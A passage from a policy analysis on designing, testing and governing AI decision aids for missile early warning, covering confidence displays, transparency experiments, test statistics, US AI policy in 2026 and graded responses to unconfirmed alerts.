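The argument for counting sources rests on arithmetic and on incidents such as the one in June 1980, when one faulty circuit caused NORAD to send false reports to two commands.

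### Labels for time, origin and exercises

A label on each record could have identified the simulated attack that entered NORAD's live computers in 1979. Such a label shows when the data were recorded, which sensor they came from, and whether they are live or part of an exercise. When software combines records, the result should carry the most cautious label among them. If one input in ten is simulated, the display should read "contains simulated data". If one important input is six hours old, the crew should see its age as well as that of the newest reading.

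Labels that mark data as live or simulated can be wrong, and a wrong label may be worse than none. If a test program fills in "live" by default, it will label a simulated attack as real. The opposite mistake could lead a crew to dismiss a real attack as an exercise, so an enemy would have good reason to tamper with labels. Digital signatures can show which machine attached a label and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the machine was set up correctly.

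For these reasons, labels work best as a second layer of protection. After 1979, NORAD built a separate test facility that kept test data away from the live system even if they were not properly labelled.

### The raw signal and the unfamiliar signal

A classifier can misread a physical signal even when the data are live and correctly labelled. The satellite's image was useful to the Soviet crew in September 1983. A modern aid could show a small image of the suspected plume beside the word "missile", along with the brightness and speed that led to the label.

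Interpreting raw data takes skill, and an officer examining an image cannot do other work at the same time. Some satellites filter their readings on board, as American ones did in the 1980s, so the raw data never reach the ground. A buyer who wants operators to see the raw signal must therefore decide this before engineers choose what the satellite transmits.

The aid can also warn that a reading is unlike anything in its training data. One simple method measures how far each feature of the reading lies from the average for familiar missiles, in units of the usual spread:

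D = √[((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …].

Here x is the measured value, μ the average and σ the spread. Suppose familiar plumes have an average brightness of 100 with a spread of 10, and an average speed of 2.0 kilometres a second with a spread of 0.2. A plume with a brightness of 150 and a speed of 2.4 is five spreads from the average on brightness and two on speed, so D is √(5² + 2²) = √29, or about 5.4. If the developers set the limit at 4, the display would show "unfamiliar signature" instead of a class and a score.

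A low limit can produce too many warnings. At the published rate of 6,500 potential missile events a month, a limit that wrongly flags 1% of familiar events would interrupt the crew about twice a day. That rate seems manageable, but unusual movements and new weapons could push it much higher in a crisis. With a high limit, more strange objects would get a confident label and no warning. No setting of the limit would catch an object that flies like a familiar missile, as the Norwegian research rocket did in 1995.

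An enemy's newest missile is also likely to be unfamiliar to the aid. When the aid leaves an object unclassified, it must therefore keep the object on the screen as "object detected, type unknown", or the operator could miss an attack.

### When the evidence points both ways

Fusion can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose an infrared sensor's software gives "missile" 90% and "background" 10%, while the radar's software gives the reverse. Multiplying the shares and rescaling them gives "missile" 50%. Two sensors that each gave 50% would produce the same result, but the two cases call for different responses. In the first, one sensor is probably faulty, deceived or observing something that neither program has a category for. In the second, neither sensor has provided much evidence either way, and waiting for more data may be enough.

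A common measure of conflict adds up the weight on combinations that contradict each other:

K = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

For the two undecided sensors, K is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. K separates the cases, and it would have exposed the conflict in Zadeh's example, where fusion rated a missile as certain although both sources gave it a very low probability. But an officer might reasonably read a conflict score of 50% as serious disagreement when both sensors' readings are merely inconclusive. Showing "infrared 90%, radar 10%" on the screen is clearer and takes only four words. Software could still use K to decide when to highlight that line, provided the calculation leaves out sensors that cannot yet detect the object.

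The display can also show the strongest evidence against the alert. Most warning software is built to find threats, so evidence for an alert tends to fill the screen. Sankaran proposed an algorithm that would assemble the evidence that an alert is false, and quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the decision-maker's role is now "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems".

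A modest version of Sankaran's idea needs no separate algorithm, because the aid already has to weigh each piece of evidence. If a bright plume has a likelihood ratio of 20, its speed 5, the small number of launches 0.3 and the lack of a radar detection 0.05, the display would highlight the lack of a radar detection, because it lowers the odds of an attack most.

Officers will soon ignore this line if it always contains something. The aid could show an item only if it cuts the odds to a third or less, and otherwise write "no strong contrary evidence in these data". The words "in these data" are needed because software without access to civilian launch notices cannot find that the launch is a scheduled test, and an officer might take an unqualified "none found" as a second confirmation.

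### Readable rules

Another proposal is to replace opaque models with ones whose rules people can read. In his article for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala recommends pairing rough sets, which leave ambiguous cases undetermined, with fuzzy logic, which treats descriptions as matters of degree. For example, a plume might count as "bright" to degree 0.9 and "rising fast" to degree 0.6. A rule that requires both usually takes the lower figure, so "missile" would get 0.6, which is a degree of truth rather than a probability. An officer can see at once that speed is the weaker part of the case, and can check it.

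Marwala writes about forecasts of conflict, which officials may have days to check, and he reports no test results. His argument that readable systems are easier to challenge is sound. The main objection is that they may be less accurate. Whether lower accuracy is acceptable depends on the type of error. Suppose an opaque model produces 100 false alerts and the crew recognises half of them, while a readable model produces 150 and the crew recognises 80%. The crew would then believe 50 false alerts from the opaque model and only 30 from the readable one. Readability doesn't help in this way with missed attacks, because there is no alert for the crew to read.

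Marwala suggests using a readable model to explain a complex one. For missile warning, it would be safer to present the readable model as a second opinion, because its rules describe its own calculation and may have little to do with why the complex model raised the alert. Disagreement between the two models would be useful to the crew, but agreement would be less so because both use the same sensor data.

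### The Army's experiments on transparency

Psychologists have studied displays of this kind as agent transparency, meaning how well a person can tell what an automated system is doing and why. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) introduced the US Army Research Laboratory's main framework, the SAT model, which has three levels. The first level covers the system's goals and current actions, so a warning aid might show "assessing track 12". The second covers its reasoning, such as "bright and rising, no radar contact", and the third covers predicted outcomes, such as "predicted impact in nine minutes". Some experiments also add the system's uncertainty.

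*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test in which participants directed uncrewed vehicles using software that suggested two plans for each mission. The test compared three levels of transparency, with eight missions at each level. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants made better decisions at higher levels of transparency, and neither their response time nor their workload increased.

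The next experiment suggests that the kind of information matters more than the amount. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies. In the first, 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for enemies. Software recommended 18 route changes, six of them wrong. One group received only the recommendations. A second group also received a short reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third received the reason and the age of the report it was based on.

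| Shown with the recommendation | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | People who accepted none, out of 20 | Average time for a correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | 2 | 7.5 seconds |
| A reason | 1.14 | 9 | 7.5 seconds |
| A reason and the report's age | 2.65 | 6 | 8.1 seconds |

A few words of explanation cut the errors by about two-thirds. The differences in time and workload were not statistically significant. The explanation probably helped because people could compare it with their commander's messages about whether there was activity on the route. Every participant had enough information to choose correctly without the software, and the explanation showed them which part of that information to check.

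Adding the report's age undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think the extra item created ambiguity, which encouraged people to defer to the software. The age came without any indication of how old was too old. A warning aid could avoid some of this ambiguity by giving a limit with the age, such as "six hours old, limit ten minutes", though the experiment did not test such wording.

In the second study, people also received information about the proposed alternative route, and the software's reasons then made little difference. A display that works on one task may therefore do little on another. The times are also hard to apply to missile warning, where a missile would keep flying while the operator decided. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, and the simulation then paused until they decided.

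Reviews of the wider literature are cautiously favourable. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence report, examined five studies and concluded that some transparency helped but too much could make performance worse. The five include the Army experiments just described, so the review is not separate confirmation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found 17 suitable experiments, just over half of them military. Transparency mostly helped people who responded to a system's proposals, without adding to their workload, but results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display.

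### Do confidence figures help?

A display of uncertainty is an attractive remedy because it takes very little space. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), an Australian study, tested whether such a display helps people spot wrong advice. In the experiment, 131 students chose vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. The software's advice was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a label describing the software as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Advice labelled "highly" confident was right 90% of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat" confident was right 60% of the time.

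| Label on the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 73% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |

Students used the labels, but did not become better at telling right advice from wrong. In every 100 missions, 20 wrong recommendations carried the lower label and five the higher. The number that students with labels accepted was therefore about

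20 × 0.26 + 5 × 0.36 = 7,

and students without labels also accepted about seven. A label changed how readily people followed the advice, without helping them to find the mistake in a particular case. The mistakes that carried high confidence became harder to catch, which is the worrying result for missile warning.

The same students saw the software's reasoning in half of their missions. With it, they were about a second faster on average, accepted more of the right advice and trusted the software slightly more. But it barely changed how often they rejected wrong advice, which was 73% of the time with the reasoning and 72% without it. They could have seen the mistakes, because when the software had overlooked a factor such as rain, the symbol for rain appeared on the map but not in the graph of the software's reasoning. People are poor at noticing that something is absent, so a warning display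 should state in words when there is no radar contact.

A smaller study found a similar result for confidence figures. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 56 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions and showed half of them the software's confidence as a percentage. The figure did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the software. But the figure was not very informative, because it ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the advice on turning was right 59% of the time in the hardest cases and always right in the easiest. The Australian test is stronger evidence because its labels were accurate.

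Some results also favour showing uncertainty. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who received updated confidence information about icing advice were less prone to automation bias. However, many of these pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016), people performed better when the display showed uncertainty but seemed to find the system less usable. Buyers who choose a display because operators like it could therefore pick one that leads to worse performance.

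More information can also overload people who have other work to do. In a US Army study, 24 military aviators handled several tasks at once while software took over some of the tasks. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports that displaying the software's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. It recommends showing this information selectively or on demand. The software took control of tasks instead of advising on a threat, but a warning crew in a crisis would be similarly busy.

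Showing logs and raw images only on request works well. It works less well for the number of sources, because an officer who does not suspect that two reports share an origin has no reason to ask.

### One alert, shown two ways

In an invented example, a warning aid reports a possible missile rising from the North Atlantic at 18:14. In the first version, the screen shows "Missile: 97%". The officer can believe or doubt the number but cannot check it.

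In the second version, the screen shows a 45-word card. An officer reading 240 words a minute can finish it in about 11 seconds.

| Line on the card | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Possible missile, North Atlantic, 18:14 | What may be happening, where and when? |
| Live data, newest reading 4 seconds old | Is this real and current, or an exercise? |
| One original source: infrared satellite (two reports) | How many separate observations are there? |
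| Radar: no confirmation; object should be visible since 18:13 | Has another kind of sensor confirmed it, and could it have? |
| Unfamiliar signature: no confidence score | Does the classifier know this kind of object? |
| Possible harmless cause: sunlight on high cloud | What else could produce this reading? |
| Next check: open raw image | What can I do about it now? |

The radar line is also the strongest evidence against the alert. To see how much the card could change, suppose the odds of a real missile were 1 to 300 before the reports arrived, and that each report had a likelihood ratio of 100. The software treated the two reports as independent:

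(1/300) × 100 × 100 ≈ 33, or 97%.

Since both came from one satellite, only one of them should count:

(1/300) × 100 ≈ 0.33, or 25%.

If the radar would have detected 90% of real missiles by now, and falsely detects something in 1% of harmless cases, the lack of a detection multiplies the odds of a real missile by about 0.1. The probability falls to 3%.

The officer still should not dismiss the alert, because the 90% figure comes from familiar missiles and this signature is unfamiliar. If it belongs to a new missile that the radar detects only half the time, the probability is about 14%. The image might settle the matter, and the card includes an instruction to open it.

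When the error in the arithmetic is known, as with the repeated report, the software should correct the score rather than just display the problem. But nobody can supply a reliable likelihood ratio for a kind of object that the developers have never seen. The officer may also know something that is missing from the system, for example that a neighbouring command is testing its equipment. The card is for those cases, because a corrected score alone would hide what the system lacks.

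### What secrecy removes from the card

Even a short card can reveal secrets. "Object should be visible since 18:13" reveals what the radar covers, and a sharp image reveals how good the satellite is. Warning crews are cleared to see much of this, but they may not be cleared to know about the agent or intercepted message behind an intelligence report. Allied officers who receive the same alert may be allowed to see even less.

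A system can often give the officer useful information about sources without naming them. The number of original sources, the age of their information and the kind of sensor reveal much less than names do. Code numbers can show that two reports have the same origin without identifying it, although a reader who knows that only one agent works in a certain ministry may guess who it is. Where even the type of source is secret, the card could state that a cleared analyst has compared the reports and found them independent. The officer must then trust the analyst, who must have made the comparison before the alert.

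DIU asks for access controls that support several partners, and companies will need staff with top-secret clearance. But their first demonstrations will take place in an unclassified test environment, where they can use only stand-in data to show how the display hides a source. A card that has an answer to every question in the demonstration may have several blank lines when a crew with ordinary clearances first uses it. The display should mark each of those lines "withheld" so that nobody mistakes hidden information for missing evidence.

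## How can such an aid be tested, and what should its alerts be allowed to trigger?

Nuclear warning aids are hard to train and test because there are no data from a real nuclear attack. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a short piece for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Higgins (2025) gives this as a reason such software could fail in a real crisis. Testers can measure how often an aid mistakes harmless events for missiles, but they can only simulate what it would do in a nuclear attack. Regional warning aids are easier to train and test because recent wars have provided data from thousands of real conventional missile launches.

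### What simulated attacks can prove

Testers can show with 95% confidence that an aid misses no more than 5% of attacks if it catches 59 independent attacks in a row. An aid that misses exactly 5% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n attacks in a row, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. An aid that misses more would be even less likely to catch all 59.

A simulator can produce 59,000 attacks in an afternoon, but they show only how the aid handles the simulator's idea of an attack. Say there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, and that in this case the aid would miss half of all real attacks. The chance of a miss is then at least

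0.10 × 0.50 = 5%,

however many simulated attacks the aid has caught. Engineers can reduce the 10% by comparing the simulator with real test launches. That works for a single missile. They have nothing to compare with a simulated attack by hundreds of missiles, with decoys and jamming, on a country whose satellites may already be under attack.

Higgins suggests training several algorithms on different data sets, so that one bad set does not mislead them all. This would help with ordinary data errors, but much less if every set came from the same simulator.

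### Thirty thousand trials without a false alarm

For false alarms the arithmetic is similar and the data are real. If an aid wrongly reports an attack in a share p of harmless events, the chance of n independent events without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 harmless events with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 47,000 events in total.

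At the published rate of 6,500 potential missile events a month, 30,000 events would accumulate in less than five months. But a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean about eight false alarms a year. To show that an aid would raise fewer than one false alarm every ten years, testers would need thirty years without one, because the period without false alarms must be three times as long as the interval they want to demonstrate.

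The trials also have to be independent. If flashes come in groups of ten from the same bank of cloud, 30,000 of them count as only about 3,000 trials, so the testers have shown only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Nor can a test reveal faults that appear only in conditions it doesn't include. Horowitz and colleagues cite eight F-22 fighters that lost navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007, because of a software fault that no number of flights on one side of the line would have exposed.

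The aid needs testing again after each software update, since the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. If developers replaced the model every month, each version would process only 6,500 live events, enough to show a false-alert rate below about 1 in 2,200. Engineers can recover much of the lost evidence by running stored events through the new version, which takes hours instead of months, provided nobody has tuned the model on those same events. Stored events can't show how the model would handle a new missile or a new kind of decoy, because they include no examples of either.

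### Replaying old false alarms

The easiest test is to give the aid the data from the false alarms caused by the moon over Greenland in 1960, a simulated attack in 1979, a faulty circuit in 1980, sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995. If the aid repeats one of these mistakes, its developers know what to repair.

Passing is weaker evidence. An aid that failed on 45% of such cases would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The developers will also have read about these incidents, so testers should alter the cases, for example by moving the sunlit clouds to another missile base, and withhold some unpublished cases from the developers. Usable recordings may not exist for the oldest alarms, and a case rebuilt from written accounts is partly a simulation. To replay the alarms of 1979 and 1980, testers must feed messages into the later stages of the system, so an aid that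 only classifies satellite tracks cannot be tested this way.

### Running without authority

Testers can next run the aid in shadow mode, in which it receives live data alongside the existing system but does not alert anyone. This exposes the aid to real noise, lost connections and late messages, and gives the best estimate of its false-alarm rate in ordinary conditions.

Analysts need not review every event. If the two systems disagree on 2% of 6,500 events a month, analysts would have 130 disagreements to review, or about four a day. Reviewing only disagreements would miss any mistake both systems make, so analysts should also check a random sample of the events on which the systems agree.

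A five-month trial may be too short to reveal some causes of false alerts. The false alarm of September 1983 depended on the sun's position relative to one satellite and one missile field, and such an alignment might never occur during a trial from November to February. Shadow mode also can't show how a crew would respond to the aid, since the crew never sees its output.

### Planting faults

Testers can learn more about rare errors by inserting a known fault into a copy of the data and seeing whether the aid flags it or the crew notices.

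| Planted fault | Case it imitates | Clue that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tracks exchange numbers | Possibly the Vincennes, 1988 | A sudden jump in height or speed under one number |
| An old file replaces a current one | Reportedly the strike on Minab, 2026 | The date of the recording |
| Exercise data enter the live stream | NORAD, November 1979 | The sensors have detected nothing |
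| One report arrives by two routes | The command posts, June 1980 | Both copies have the same origin |
| A radar stores the wrong direction | Flight 752, 2020 | Airliners appear far from their usual routes |

Planted faults also allow a rough estimate of how many accidental ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faults, and in the same search come across 8 faults that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers have found 80% of each, so there were about

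8 / 0.80 = 10

accidental faults, and two are still there. In practice the estimate is probably too low, because people plant the faults they can think of. Nobody at Thule in 1960 would have planted the moon.

The work has to take place on equipment that cannot reach the live network. The 1979 alarm began with test data that did.

### Timing the crew

The last test is to show a crew using the aid a false alert and measure how long they take to find the fault. The Defense Innovation Unit's requirements omit this figure, limiting the software's delay but not the officer's.

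The share of crews that find the fault in the time available is a more useful measure than the average time they take. If 28 of 40 crews find it within the three minutes available, averaging 80 seconds, and the other 12 never find it, the share is 70%. The 80-second average leaves out the 12 crews that failed.

Crews must also face simulated attacks in which nothing is wrong. Otherwise a crew that dismissed every alert would get a perfect score. Suppose crews pass on 90% of the simulated attacks and, having missed the fault, 30% of the false alerts. A crew's approval is then three times as likely for a real attack as for a false alert, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by

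0.90 / 0.30 = 3.

That is modest evidence, and without this kind of test a commander cannot know how much a crew's judgment adds to the machine's alert.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing operators under conditions close to real use, such as fatigue, distraction or pressure. People behave differently when they know that a fault is coming, so a surprise test on an ordinary night shift would come closest. However, it would mean showing a working crew a false attack, so supervisors would have to know in advance and block every outgoing message.

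### What the Pentagon and the law require

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The traceability principle requires that the relevant staff understand how a system works and how its developers built it, and that auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation. This supports good record-keeping, but the principle does not set an acceptable error rate or a time within which a crew must be able to check an alert.

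The principle's standing has been less certain since January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and told the Pentagon's digital and AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. He also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. The headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) fairly summarizes the change in tone.

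The 30-day target was written with commercial models in mind, so it matters most for the chatbots that intelligence analysts use and may never apply to a purpose-built missile classifier. For those chatbots, it leaves little time to find out how crews or analysts handle a new model's mistakes, although computers can replay stored cases in a day.

Hegseth also set up a board that can waive only requirements that do not come from statute. The board can therefore waive a test that exists only in Pentagon policy.

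Congress has written little that would help here. Section 1638 of the defence law for 2025 states a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards, which, as Hays quotes it, include "the validation of communication from command authorities" and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode described the measure as the first American policy on AI in nuclear command and noted that it allows AI in early warning. The section protects the order to launch much more clearly than the information a president would base it on.

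A 2024 rule went further, barring agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. It allowed no waivers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The rule was part of a framework accompanying a memorandum by President Biden. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This appears to end the rule as government-wide policy. Strategic Command had made much the same promise for itself in 2025.

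Trump's memorandum called for standard methods of testing and validating national-security AI within 120 days, or by early October, though officials may keep some of them secret. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is the right standard for a warning aid. The retired general Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he did not see the memorandum as "a dramatic break" with Biden's policy and that it emphasised the right things about testing. The memorandum also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but an aid that only advises probably falls outside that directive.

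In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence law for 2027 that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The ban would not affect warning aids, because they do not make that decision. The draft would also create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which is more useful for warning aids because it would give testers new cases to replay and might eventually show how often such errors happen. The bill was still not final in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

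NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises explainability, reliability and traceability, among other principles. Member states agree on these principles, but their alert thresholds still differ.

After the false report about a Chinese ship, sources told Lillis and Cohen that the government has no common standard for verifying what AI tools produce. All these documents are compatible with that claim, because an agency can have a traceable, accountable system without an agreed procedure for checking one sentence of its output. The methods due in October may provide a standard for testing the tools, but an analyst would still need one for checking a particular report.

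### Who would do the testing

A testing requirement achieves little without staff to carry it out. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, lost about half its staff in May 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Kane spent nine years advising Congress and two federal departments, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The Arms Control Association says this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would still make the office responsible for ensuring that covered systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

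In the defence law for 2026, Congress had already authorised a protected environment for testing, a cross-department evaluation team and a governance committee. Kane and Chaudhry write that by August the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed. They also fault Trump's memorandum for naming no office to take charge of assurance and providing no money for it.

The Pentagon relies largely on vendors' benchmarks. The latest public figures from a military test of Project Maven are from 2024, when the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts did so 84% of the time. Both the software and its use have changed a great deal since, so nobody outside the program can tell whether the gap has closed. The test's method is still a good one for warning aids, because it compared the machine with people doing the same task.

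Kane and Chaudhry want to speed up security approval, which checks whether software would endanger the network it runs on. They say it can take 12 to 18 months, longer than many models stay current. They would make provisional approval the norm and keep a separate, independent check of whether the software does what the vendor claims. They argue that Congress should pay for that check and place part of it in universities and federally funded research centres. Hegseth's side of the argument has some force, because a delay of 18 months can leave crews with an older and worse tool, but that delay comes from security review and doesn't justify shortening accuracy tests.

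### Reviews of the whole system

A warning aid can pass every test in isolation and still cause trouble once officials connect it to other systems. Fail-safe reviews address this problem. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that aim to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new round that takes AI into account.

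She argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. Neither assumption may hold for AI. AI also enters through intelligence analysis and cyber operations, not only the command system, so a review limited to nuclear equipment could overlook a chatbot whose summary reaches a warning centre. Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is in use, which seems achievable even in a secret system because it depends more on access than on new science. However, a review every few years will miss changes to a model that is updated every few months.

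The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would examine each use of AI more closely. Its author, a policy fellow, wants Strategic Command, the agency responsible for nuclear warheads and three Pentagon bodies to write a common risk framework. It would cover three things:

- how often a model invents false content, measured on data like those it will meet in service
- how far operators defer to it
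- how the software and its operators hold up under simulated attacks by hackers, including tampered training data

The framework would apply stricter oversight to uses that directly affect escalation, such as early warning, than to modelling how warheads age, for example. It does not yet have pass marks, and setting them would be the hard part because somebody would have to decide how many false alarms a year are acceptable.

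The Pentagon's digital and AI office would apply the framework together with Strategic Command. That choice looks worse after January 2026, because the office must now measure how fast the Pentagon deploys AI and help remove the obstacles. Kane and Chaudhry also report that its responsible-AI unit has lost staff. An office with a monthly target for speed is poorly placed to tell a commander that an aid is not ready. The independent test office would be a better judge if it had enough staff.

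### When nobody can check the alert in time

Even a well-tested aid will sometimes raise an alert that nobody can confirm before a decision is due. Commanders can decide beforehand what an unconfirmed alert is allowed to trigger.

In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua proposes four questions for deciding what an alert may trigger. Is the response visible to others? Can leaders reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later options before anyone understands what is happening? He says procedures should distinguish between internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible movements, public signals and promises to allies. He does not rank particular steps, but the usual ones can be sorted fairly clearly using his questions.

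| Response to an alert | Visible? | Reversible? | Committing? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare data with another command | No | Yes | No | No |
| Start bomber engines | Possibly | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Send bombers into the air | Yes | Yes, until fuel runs low | Somewhat | Later, when they must land |
| Accuse the other side in public | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Launch land-based missiles | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

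In June 1980 the bomber crews only started their engines, so the false alert did little more than use fuel and cause anxiety. The Chinese ship in 2026 is a less reassuring case, because boarding it would have been visible and hard to undo. No incoming missile limited the time for checking, so aircraft could have followed the ship while someone checked its manifest.

The case for grading responses is that the threshold for acting differs from step to step. A step is justified when the probability that the alert is real exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm done by taking the step needlessly and M is the harm done by failing to take it in a real attack. Suppose an alert is 25% likely to be real. If starting the engines for nothing does 1 unit of harm, and failing to start them in a real attack does 99, the threshold is 1%, so the crews should start them.

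For a missile launch, by contrast, acting on a false alert does more harm than failing to act on a real one. Launching does not stop the incoming warheads, so M includes only what the country loses by having its own missiles destroyed on the ground, while F is the harm from a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. If F is 99 times M, the threshold is 99%.

Reversible steps are not always harmless. Phua's main worry is that a sensible precaution changes the situation that leaders are trying to understand. An opponent may see extra surveillance as a search for targets, or a deployment as preparation to attack, and respond in kind. Suppose each side answers the other's latest step with one r times as large. The steps then add up to

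1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

If r is 0.5, the first precaution grows to twice its size and stops. If r is 0.9, it grows to ten times its size, and if r is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The model is crude, but it shows why visibility matters as much as reversibility, since the other side can't answer a step it does not see. Phua's own example is the Chinese exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which neighbouring governments could read as a political signal, as coercion or as preparation for war. He stresses that AI played no part in that crisis. His evidence is a plausible argument and a few historical cases. Nobody has tested whether crews or leaders make better decisions when they use the four questions.

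### Buying time, and what it costs

The other remedy is to allow more time for checking. Suppose the alert from one infrared satellite is 25% likely to be real, and the radar detects 95% of real missiles and raises a false detection in 1% of harmless cases. Waiting about ten minutes, until the object should be in the radar's view, raises the probability to 97% if the radar detects it and lowers it to about 2% if it does not. Few investments in software could improve a decision as much.

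Higgins would keep other sources of information available for checking an AI's conclusions and make sure that the warning system still works without the AI. He also wants AI to help create time for decisions, but that time is easy to lose. If an aid saves the crew a minute and the command then sets its deadline a minute earlier, the crew has no more time to think than before. A government that wants the extra time has to set a firm deadline before introducing the aid.

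It could also rule out launching land-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive, so that no alert forces a decision to launch within minutes.

Defenders of prompt launch reply that a country that waits may lose its land-based missiles, and that an enemy who expects to destroy them on the ground may be more tempted to strike. The simple formula leaves out this possible increase in the risk of a real attack. Nobody can measure the effect, but it is probably small for the United States while its submarines can survive an attack, and larger for a country with few missiles in known places. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries with less secure nuclear forces to accept more risk from automation for the same reason. Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on a valid order and must never launch without one. Limiting what unconfirmed alerts can trigger helps meet the second requirement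 but makes the first somewhat harder to meet.

In regional warning, delay does harm sooner. Soldiers under attack from a short-range missile may have only a few minutes to reach shelter, and a commander who waits for a second sensor to confirm the attack may lose some of them. Taking shelter is reversible, so even a weak alert should trigger it, although people will respond more slowly if most alerts are false. Firing an interceptor is harder to classify, because it can't be undone, but holding fire may lead to the deaths of the people it was meant to protect. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 faced this choice. A sensible rule would treat aircraft and missiles differently, because there is usually time to radio an aircraft or check it again, but not a falling missile. Phua himself agrees that delay is unacceptable in some crises.

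An enemy that knows the other side will not act without radar confirmation has a reason to destroy or jam the radars first. The confirmation rule therefore has to treat a radar that has gone dead differently from one that is working and detects nothing. The sudden loss of several radars is evidence of an attack, though a power failure or a software fault can also cause it. Officers should decide in peacetime what actions such a loss permits.
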